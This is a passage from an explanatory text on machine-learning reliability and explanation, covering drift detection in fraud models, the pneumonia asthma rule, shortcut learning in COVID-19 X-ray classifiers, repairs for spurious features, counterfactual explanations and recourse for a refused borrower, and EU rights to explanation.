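Solozobov tested how well such proxies detect drift, using about 590,000 online card transactions from a six-month period. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and then altered later data in known ways. Three kinds of monitor tracked the inputs, the distribution of the model's scores, and its confidence. Together they detected the drift in every later 30-day window in which the inputs had changed, but they never detected concept drift when the inputs stayed the same.

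This failure was inevitable for the same reason that the lender can't tell apart two years with identical applications. Solozobov did not include prediction attributions, but adding them would not have helped. The failure matters especially for fraud because fraudsters try to make their transactions look legitimate.

A model's confidence may be falsely reassuring. Some tools estimate accuracy from the probabilities that a model reports. If the model gives each of 100 borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, the tool estimates that 90 will repay. After concept drift, perhaps only 50 will, but the estimate stays at 90 until somebody compares it with real outcomes.

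Solozobov also tries to measure how quickly an operator's evidence becomes too old to support decisions. He combines four quantities into a score from 0 to 1: the share of decisions with known outcomes, the age of the latest outcomes, the model's reliability, and how well the evidence represents current cases. He treats any score below 0.5 as inadequate. In his simulation, the score on day 60 was 0.42 even without drift, and 0.24 with concept drift. The exact figures are of little use to other operators, because he chose the weights for fraud detection and used a deliberately simple model. But they illustrate that the absence of alarms is less reassuring the longer an operator goes without new outcomes.

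The best remedy is to get some outcomes sooner. A lender may wait years for the result of a loan, but it knows within weeks who has missed the first instalment. If high earners in the latest group miss it more often than those in earlier groups did, income may be losing its predictive value. Solozobov warns that early outcomes may not be typical of later ones, and that the usual timing can change. Complaints and staff overrides can also point to concept drift, although they may rise for other reasons, such as a new policy. He rates these signals as only moderately good at revealing concept drift, based on his judgement rather than a test. They are still better than input and score monitors, which can't reveal it if the inputs stay the same.

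### Explanations after drift and retraining

Drift can also affect the explanations themselves. Ozechi (2026) studied this in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using the same card transactions. His model, an isolation forest, flags a transaction as unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the others. An explanation method ranks the inputs by their role in those splits. Ozechi checked the ranking's faithfulness with a form of deletion test, replacing the five top-ranked inputs with typical values from the training data and measuring how much the model's score changed.

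He trained one model on the first 60% of the transactions and ran it unchanged on four later periods. The average change in score fell from 3.49% in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a decline of 9.1%. The importance rankings stayed similar across periods, so someone who checked only the rankings would have seen little reason for concern.

The decline is small, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations got worse. According to Ozechi's measurements, the model's decisions came to depend on more inputs, so replacing any five of them should have less effect. The model also became worse at finding fraud over the same four periods, so the experiment doesn't show explanations decaying while a model continues to perform well.

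Ozechi's results on retraining are clearer. For each later period, he trained a new model on all the data so far and tested it with two sets of explanations, its own and those of the original model. Replacing the five inputs named in the old explanations changed the new model's score by only 72% to 77% as much as replacing the five named in its own. This gap did not widen over time. Replacing the inputs named in the old explanations still had at least 13 times the effect of replacing inputs chosen at random, so the old explanations retained much of their value. He studied one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method, and the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

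A change to a model can make old explanations wrong even if the applicants stay the same. If the lender retrains the loan model and the penalty for a missed payment falls from 15 points to 10, Anna's extra missed payment lowers her score by 10 points relative to the average applicant instead of 15. A loan officer who relied on the old figure would overestimate its effect. The attribution monitor would also show a change in the attribution for missed payments, although only the model had changed. The lender has to recalculate Anna's explanation and the monitor's baseline whenever it retrains the model, and keep the old explanation with the old decision in case she challenges it.

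## Finding and correcting a wrong rule in a model

A monitor that looks for changes can't find a fault that was in the model from the start. Training produces such faults when past cases contain a pattern that the operator shouldn't act on. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

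### A rule that was true in the records

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system, which produced readable if-then rules, learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's slides for a later talk (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

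The rule correctly described what happened to asthmatic patients who got the usual care. But the hospitals wanted to know whom they could safely send home, and following a model with this rule would have meant withholding the care that was keeping these patients alive.

Testing on held-out patients could not expose the problem, because the same hospitals had treated them the same way. Suppose 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model that predicts 6% looks accurate on the held-out records, and one that predicts 20% looks badly wrong.

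The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule too. They knew of possible repairs, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to send them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

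### Editing one term of an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on one of the project's datasets. The loan formula multiplies each input by a fixed weight. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, and this version also includes a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

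Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$, and $f_{jk}$ is a term for inputs $j$ and $k$ together, which the software displays as a coloured grid. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 pair terms. The training procedure selected the 10 pairs from 1,035 possible ones. A doctor can look at each of the 56 graphs separately. The age curve, for instance, is flat until about 50 and rises steeply from the late sixties.

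Making the model readable reduced its accuracy little, if at all. On 4,352 held-out patients, it had an AUC of 0.857. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, had 0.846. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data.

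The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and an expert can correct this without changing the other terms. Suppose a patient without asthma has a 10% predicted risk and the asthma term is −0.5 (an invented figure). The same patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 6%. Setting the term to zero raises that prediction to 10%, and setting it to +0.5 raises it to 15%.

Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. The loan formula lacks this property, so deleting its three points for each year in the job would drop the average applicant from 93 points to 75. To avoid this, the lender would have to rewrite the term as 18 + 3 × (years − 6) and delete only the second part. The average applicant would then keep 93 points, and Anna would rise from 62 to 68.

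Caruana and colleagues also found suspicious terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients, like asthma patients, receive earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rule-based system had learned no rule about chest pain, but the neural network probably had. If so, correcting only the asthma rule would have left the network dangerous, and the researchers were right to worry about faults they couldn't see.

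The graphs also revealed a fault in the data. The heart-rate curve was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the records contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had entered 0 for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured. If a hospital later entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would have no data to support that part of its prediction.

Reading a model only helps, though, if the reader knows enough medicine to find a term suspicious, and larger models are harder to read. The same researchers built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their paper explains it through three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk.

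The edit is also difficult to verify. The edited model will probably do slightly worse on held-out patients, because the asthma rule is true of them. The ideal test would use asthmatic patients treated at home, but sending them home for this purpose would be unethical. The new value therefore depends on medical judgement. Even a value of zero is probably too low, since it implies that asthma makes no difference.

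### X-ray classifiers that recognised the source of the image

An image network has no list of terms for a doctor to read. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. Their COVID-positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and their negative images from a single American hospital. A network could therefore do well just by recognising which collection an image came from. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

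The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers checked other possible reasons for the drop, but simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original networks when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 as positive.

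The drop suggested that the networks relied on something specific to the original collections, but it didn't show what. Saliency maps offered some candidates. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. Another kind of network, trained to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, also changed the markers and borders. It changed the lungs too, which suggests that networks can learn real signs of the disease.

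To confirm that the networks used these features, the researchers edited the images. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a network used the features but not how much those features mattered across all patients.

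Data from other hospitals would not have revealed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex about as well in X-rays from new hospitals as in those from the hospitals they were trained on. If more men than women tested positive everywhere, a network could use sex instead of signs of disease and still do well in the new hospitals.

At least one of the published models reached several hospitals, according to the Allen School, but it is unclear whether doctors used it on patients. DeGrave thinks clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

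### Searching for a fault that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues suspected a shortcut before they made any saliency maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the user has no such suspicion. A spurious feature is one that predicts the outcome in the training data but not reliably once the model is in use. To create one, the researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In hand X-rays, for instance, they put the tag on images of children who had not reached puberty.

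They then checked that the networks used the planted feature. They added it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class whose training images had contained it. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever planted feature they added.

When an image contained the tag, attributions from the faulty networks usually highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But attributions from normal networks often highlighted the tag too, so an engineer could easily suspect a fault that didn't exist. No attribution method reliably revealed the blurred background.

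An attribution map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. On images without the tag, maps from normal and faulty networks did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which the researchers describe as weak. But an engineer who has only the faulty network can't make this comparison, and nothing in these maps points to a tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible spurious features. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

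| What participants saw besides predictions | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had been warned and were shown TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user has named in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users mostly need to know what they are looking for. Attribution maps and TCAV still had some effect without a warning, lowering the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. A doubtful engineer might investigate further, which the study didn't let participants do. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes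 another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown spurious features, and argues that some explanations may do so.

Newer methods reduce the need for a person to guess the feature. Janizek pointed out that an X-ray system can look fine on a handful of images and that problems become clear only across many. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) apply this idea to sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They cut out the parts of many recordings that best explain a classifier's decisions, have AI models describe each part in words, and use a language model to find what the descriptions have in common. The method revealed a classifier that relied on laughter to detect applause. They tested it on datasets in which they controlled the spurious features, so it may do less well on faults that nobody planted.

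*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) goes further by testing whether a model uses the patterns found. The system searches for shortcuts in text classifiers, including some that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposes patterns in the text, and the system keeps those that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. In one dataset, for example, the word "never" is linked to contradiction. A classifier trained on that data may not use the word, so the system rewrites sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and measures how the classifier's prediction changes.

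The classifier BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and the similar RoBERTa relied on six. On film reviews, the system found correlations in the data but no sign that the classifier used them. This is encouraging, because a system that reported a fault in every model would be useless. But the system can find only patterns that a language model generates and can write as a short computer test. BERT and RoBERTa are also small and old by current standards.

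### Choosing a repair

An operator who has found a wrong rule has several ways to correct it:

| Repair | What the operator must know | How to verify it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an input and retrain | Which input is at fault, and which others carry the same information | Compare outputs for the people affected, before and after | A correlated input takes over |
| Edit a term | Which term is wrong, and what it should be | Experts review the new term and the predictions that change | The new value is wrong, or other terms contain part of the same rule |
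| Add counterexamples | Which kinds of case the data lack | Measure accuracy for each kind of case separately | The cases are too rare, or the new data have their own shortcuts |
| Penalise reliance on a feature | Where the feature appears in the training cases | Change the feature in new cases and check the output | The model still uses the feature in a way the penalty doesn't measure |
| Add a rule outside the model | Which cases go wrong, and what decision is safe | Run those cases through the whole system | It misses unknown faults and badly recorded cases |

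Removing an input and retraining the model may accomplish nothing, because another input can take its place. Suppose the lender removes years in the current job because this input penalises people who left work to raise children. Its files also record how many years in a row each applicant has paid into a pension, and the two numbers are usually the same. After retraining, the model will give about three points for each pension year. A parent who returned to work a year ago has a 1 in both fields, so their score won't change. In the pneumonia model, retraining without asthma could similarly shift part of asthma's effect to chronic lung disease or wheezing. Setting the asthma term to zero without retraining avoids this, but it leaves in place any part of the pattern that the other terms already contain.

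Developers can attempt a similar edit inside a neural network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a method that compares the network's internal activity on images with and without a feature, such as a watermark, then removes the component that corresponds to the feature. This can harm the network if the same component also carries useful information. Later retraining of the network's earlier layers may also undo the repair, because those layers may encode the watermark in a different way.

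Counterexamples are cases where the spurious feature and the correct answer disagree, such as healthy patients whose X-rays have the marker style typical of COVID-19 images. Janizek says the usual correction techniques fail without such cases, as with the original X-ray data. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, more images don't necessarily help, but better-annotated and less biased ones can. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, but these networks also did badly elsewhere. Developers can check new data for shortcuts they can name. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one popular COVID-19 dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

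If a few counterexamples exist, developers can give them more influence in training. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the last layer of their classifiers, on groups balanced by whether a shortcut was present. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test designed to make such shortcuts fail. On a dataset of online comments, they matched an earlier method's 70.1% accuracy for the worst-served group without hand-labeling the groups.

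A developer can also penalise reliance on a feature during training. In simplified form, training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j m_{ij}\Big(\frac{\partial f_w(x_i)}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if a person has marked pixel $j$ of image $i$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction in the last term is the gradient, so the penalty punishes a network whose output changes when a marked pixel changes slightly. But a network can be insensitive to slight changes in a hospital tag and still respond when the whole tag disappears. A saliency map based on the same gradients could then suggest that the repair had worked. Swapping the tags, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers, is a better check. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that its own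 way of training on stated reasons beat a gradient penalty on all three of its datasets with spurious features.

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under conditions that a hospital might face. Most of their tests used 1,000 images, and the spurious feature matched the correct answer in up to 98% of a class. Some combinations of feature and answer appeared in only eight training images and two validation images. Developers use validation images to choose between versions of a repair, but accuracy measured on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is little help in choosing. The researchers could judge the final results on much larger test sets, which a hospital with so few images would not have.

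Repairs that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't. The most consistent one alters images until the network's prediction changes, then trains the network on these artificial counterexamples. The other four require labels showing which images contain the feature. Grouping similar attribution maps to produce these labels automatically worked poorly when the feature was complex or counterexamples were very rare.

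Adding a rule outside the model requires no retraining. A hospital could admit every pneumonia patient with asthma, whatever the predicted risk, and staff could check the rule by entering asthmatic patients and confirming that the system admits them all. The rule would miss patients whose asthma is not on file, and it would not help those with chest pain. Such a rule is harder to apply to the COVID-19 networks. Every X-ray has borders and a patient in some position, so a rule could not pick out a separate group of cases to send to a doctor.

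## What would have to change for a different outcome

Anna can change her circumstances and apply again, or challenge the lender's refusal. For either, she needs to know what would have led the lender to approve her. A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's inputs would have had to differ for the model's output to change. For example, Anna might be told, "You would have got the loan if you had earned 59,000 euros instead of 40,000."

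In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving such explanations to everyone subject to an automated decision, even a favourable one. They wrote that an explanation can help people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result from the same model. In their view, none of this requires people to understand the model's internal logic. A lender could explain a refusal without revealing its formula, and the size of a neural network would not matter, because the explanation describes facts about the applicant and not the network's weights.

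### Finding the nearest approved case

Several changes would get Anna to 100 points. To choose among them, Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest, which they find by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

$x$ stands for Anna's real inputs, $x'$ for an altered version of them, $f_w$ for the model and $y'$ for the desired output, here 100 points. The first term penalises an $x'$ that misses the target, and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from $x$. The program searches for the best $x'$ and keeps raising $\lambda$, which multiplies the first term, until the model's output for $x'$ is close enough to $y'$. The software that trains a model by adjusting its weights to fit fixed past cases can also run this search, which adjusts the case while the weights stay fixed.

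The distance term has to compare euros with missed payments and years. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is a typical gap between an applicant's value for input $k$ and the middle value among all applicants. A change therefore counts as small if applicants often differ by that much anyway. Suppose the typical gaps are 10,000 euros, one missed payment and three years.

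| Change to Anna's file | Income (€ thousand) | Missed payments | Years in job | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 59 | 2 | 4 | 118 − 30 + 12 = 100 | 1.9 |
| One missed payment fewer, higher income | 51.5 | 1 | 4 | 103 − 15 + 12 = 100 | 2.15 |
| No missed payments, slightly higher income | 44 | 0 | 4 | 88 − 0 + 12 = 100 | 2.4 |
| Longer in the job | 40 | 2 | 17 | 80 − 30 + 51 = 101 | 4.3 |
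| No missed payments, nothing else | 40 | 0 | 4 | 80 − 0 + 12 = 92 | 2.0, but a refusal |

The search returns the first row. Changing Anna's income by one unit of distance adds 20 points, compared with 15 for missed payments and 9 for years in the job, so the smallest total change alters only her income. Measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences tends to produce answers that change few inputs, which people find easier to understand.

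Other distances can give useless answers. If the program adds up squared differences without scaling them, the nearest approved version of Anna earns 40,300 euros, has been in her job for about four and a half years and has missed −0.4 payments. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned fractions and negative numbers for race until the researchers excluded them.

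Different sensible distance measures can pick different counterfactuals as the nearest. If incomes varied less, with a typical gap of 5,000 euros, the raise to 59,000 would be 3.8 units away and the clean record with 44,000 only 2.8, so the program would give Anna the other answer even though the model is the same. Wachter and colleagues call their formula a first choice that users should adapt to the task, and they think several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than the nearest one alone.

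None of these answers follows from the attributions for the same refusal. Compared with the average applicant or with Clara, Anna loses more points through missed payments than through anything else. If the lender told her only that, she might reasonably conclude that a clean record would get her the loan, but it would leave her at 92. Attributions divide up the gap between two existing cases, but a counterfactual tells her what to change, and that depends on how far each input can move. Her income can keep rising, while her missed payments can't fall below zero.

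### Advice that a person can follow

The search doesn't ask whether Anna can make the change. Her missed payments are in the past, so a counterfactual that removes them may be true but gives her nothing to do. Recourse is the usual term for actions by which an affected person can get a better decision in future. In 2019, Berk Ustun and colleagues added this requirement to the search. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, restate their version roughly as follows:

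$$\min_{\delta \in F} \; \mathrm{cost}(\delta; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x + \delta) = \text{approval}$$

The program now looks for a set of changes $\delta$ within $F$, the changes open to this person. The model's decision is $h$. $F$ excludes becoming younger, changing race and, for Anna, having missed fewer payments. The program uses a cost function instead of the distance, because a difference that is common among applicants may still be hard for a particular person to achieve. Anna can still earn more, stay longer in her job, or do some of each. If she stays for another year, an income of 57,500 euros will be enough.

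Karimi and colleagues object to the expression $x + \delta$ because it assumes that Anna can change one input and leave the others as they are. If she finds a new job at 59,000 euros, her years in the job drop to zero, and she scores only 88. She would need a salary of 65,000 euros to get the loan on her first day in the new job, or four years there at 59,000. The counterfactual was true, since the model approves someone with an income of 59,000 euros, two missed payments and four years in the job. But Anna could meet that description only if her present employer gave her a raise.

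Side effects can also make advice too demanding. In one of their examples, a bank lends to people whose salary plus five times their savings reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and savings of 25,000 falls short by 25,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to 85,000 dollars also adds 3,000 to the applicant's savings, which is enough to qualify. An applicant who followed the salary counterfactual would look for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

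Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual reliably produces the case it describes only if the changed inputs don't affect any others. They propose searching instead for the easiest action, taking into account everything it would change. This requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which is much harder to obtain than the lender's formula.

Wachter and colleagues left causes out on purpose. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people also use counterfactuals to check their files for mistakes. A clerk who mistypes Anna's income doesn't change her years in the job, so treating the inputs as separate is sensible for finding mistakes, but not for telling people how to improve their chances. Still, the lender could avoid some bad advice without a full causal model, just by knowing that a new job resets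 the years to zero.

### Advice that expires

Suppose Anna's employer gives her the raise a few months later, and she applies again with exactly 100 points. If the lender has meanwhile raised its threshold to 105, it will refuse her a second time, although she did what it told her to do.

The threshold may rise because other people took the same advice. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) simulates a competition in which a fixed number of applicants succeed in each round. Rejected applicants learn how to reach the latest threshold. Some manage it and reapply, competing with each other and with newcomers, which pushes the threshold up. When the advice aimed at the last threshold, as is usual, only about 40% of those who carried it out and reapplied were accepted.

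Their own system learns how far above the last threshold people need to aim and which inputs they find easiest to change. It can make the advice hold for about 95% of those who follow it, but the longer the advice has to remain valid, the fewer people manage to follow it. The evidence comes from simulated applicants, some with starting data from real German credit records, and the researchers assume that changing one input doesn't affect another. The problem also depends on scarcity, because a lender with enough money for everyone who reaches 100 points has no need to raise its threshold when more people qualify.

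*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that advice can fail even if the threshold and the model stay the same, because people's circumstances can change while they act. If local wages fell by 5%, Anna's raise of 19,000 euros would take her from 38,000 to 57,000 instead of from 40,000 to 59,000, and she would score 96. De Toni and colleagues prove that even methods that allow for causes and for errors in a person's data can fail over time unless the world is stationary, meaning its patterns don't change. In their simulations, advice failed more often when the trend was stronger. They propose planning for the date when the action takes effect, but the lender would then need a good forecast of wages and everything else that enters the score.

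The lender may also replace the model. Many models can predict repayment about equally well, but a change that gets an applicant approved by one may not be enough for another. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, trained 24 similarly accurate linear models on German credit data and limited how much each rejected applicant could change. On average, 92.5% of applicants could get approved by a given model within that limit, but only 57.2% could get approved by all 24 with the same change. When the limit was two and a half times as high, Jabbari's method found such a change for nearly everyone. Applicants can therefore often protect themselves against a new model, but they have to do more than the current one requires.

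How much a person would have to change depends on the method. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods and found that none was best in every case. On a linear model of the COMPAS data, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed one input per person on average, while two methods designed to give more robust advice changed all seven. The researchers also tested seven methods on a neural network for credit decisions, then replaced the network with one trained on a different version of the data. The share of advice that worked with both networks ranged from 34% to 100%. The method that scored 100% had produced no working advice for a network trained on the COMPAS data, so a lender could not safely choose a method from one test. The second credit dataset is a corrected version of the first, so the test did not measure whether advice keeps working as time passes.

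### Who should bear the risk

Methods for robust advice usually look for a change that a randomly chosen future model would probably accept. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue that this leaves the whole burden with the applicant and makes people conform, because the safest target is a profile shared by many successful applicants and few unsuccessful ones, and such profiles mostly reflect how the majority lives. In hiring, for example, robust advice may favour a formal degree over the less usual routes taken by self-taught applicants. In most of the 36 datasets they tested, advice that survived model updates more often also came with larger differences between demographic groups in the burden of rejection and recourse.

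Ganesh and colleagues want the operator to share the work. Developers often train several models before they release one, so they could choose among equally good models the one that keeps the most promises. Suppose Anna's advice has a probability $p$ of surviving a randomly chosen new model. If the lender trains $k$ such models, the probability that at least one of them accepts her is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

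If Anna's advice has an even chance of remaining valid under each of ten models, the chance that it remains valid under at least one is 99.9%. This figure is too optimistic for a real lender, which has to use one model for everybody, because the model that works for Anna may invalidate someone else's advice. In their experiments, Ganesh and colleagues therefore picked the model under which the largest share of past advice remained valid. Choosing from ten models increased this share and choosing from 100 increased it further, mostly where about half of the advice would otherwise have remained valid, but the share did not always reach 100%.

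A lender could also promise, for example, to approve Anna at 59,000 euros if she reapplies within a year and nothing else in her file gets worse. The lender would then carry the risk of its own changes. This seems fair if the threshold rises because more good applicants have come forward. It is harder to defend if the threshold rises because borrowers with 100 points have started to default, since the promise might leave Anna with a debt she can't repay.

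### Challenging a past decision

A person seeking recourse accepts the refusal as given. A person who thinks the lender made a mistake wants to contest the decision, which means having it reviewed and perhaps reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that recourse and contestation require different information. Someone seeking recourse can cooperate with the institution because both assume that the model works properly. But someone contesting a decision suspects an error, and the institution may prefer that nobody finds it.

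The useful inputs also differ, because people seeking recourse need to hear about things they can change, while people contesting a decision often need to hear about things they can't change and that should not have counted, such as race or sex. For the law school network, Wachter and colleagues' program reported that one black student's predicted grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 in the entrance exam "and you were 'white'". This is absurd as advice but would be valuable evidence in a complaint. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes.

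A true counterfactual can mislead when the data contain errors. After the credit agency's double-counting, Ben has 85 points. With the typical gaps from Anna's example, the nearest counterfactual is that he would have got the loan with an income of 57,500 euros, which is 0.75 units away. The alternative, one missed payment fewer, is a full unit away. Ben would therefore be advised to earn 7,500 euros more because of the agency's mistake. The 'one missed payment fewer' counterfactual would have alerted him to the error, because he knows that he missed only one payment. Huang and Grote discuss a similar mortgage refusal and sensibly conclude that the bank should show applicants the data it holds and ask whether the data are correct.

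Discrimination is harder to find. A model might refuse a black woman and still refuse her if the analyst changes only her race or only her sex, but approve her if both change. To check for this, the analyst has to test combinations of protected characteristics, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Even then, the test can miss indirect effects. Changing Anna's sex would leave her score at 62, even though the points for years in a job may disadvantage parents who took time out of work.

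Sometimes the model follows a pattern that is right for most people but wrong for this person. For example, Anna missed payments while she was in hospital, and those are poor evidence about whether she will repay. Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence that is good enough to trigger a review and evidence that is good enough to overturn the decision. Her hospital stay might justify a review but not a different decision, because a clean record alone wouldn't get her the loan.

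An institution with many true counterfactuals to choose from can pick one that suits it, and it may also be able to shape the model that produces them. In 2021, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that developers can train a model whose counterfactuals become much easier for a favoured group to meet after a slight change to the inputs. An auditor who checked only the counterfactuals for the unchanged inputs would find them equally demanding for different groups.

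Huang and Grote propose letting affected people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Ben could ask what would have happened with one missed payment, regardless of which change the lender's program ranks as nearest. They also recommend case workers who know the law, the subject and the model, because people may not realise which facts about themselves matter. These proposals are costly, and the answers can reveal how the model works. If the lender answered with scores, Anna could work out all three weights of the loan formula from her own score and three well-chosen questions. Huang and Grote's argument is philosophical, and they have not tested whether people with such help win more justified challenges. Their examples still give good reason to doubt that one automatically chosen sentence is enough.

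### Explanations under EU law

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them if, for instance, a contract requires them or the person consents, but the organisation must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the law's non-binding preamble.

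The EU Court of Justice has since read Article 15 more generously. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

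The Court linked this right to Article 22, reasoning that people need to understand a decision before they can effectively contest it. It also ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

If a lender followed the Court's suggestion and told Ben about the income of 57,500 euros, he still wouldn't learn that his missed payment had been counted twice. But Article 15 also entitles him to a copy of his personal data, where he would see two missed payments instead of one. He could then use his right to have wrong data corrected, which would help him more than any counterfactual.

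These rules can still apply when a person is involved in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a model's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including the credit scoring of individuals. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't require a counterfactual, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already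 provide the same right.

A refused borrower probably can't count on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, and until then the GDPR is the safer basis for a request. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not in the chapter of the Act whose main duties the 2026 amendments postponed. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules for the listed uses don't start until the December 2027 date.

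### Reasons for refusal in the United States

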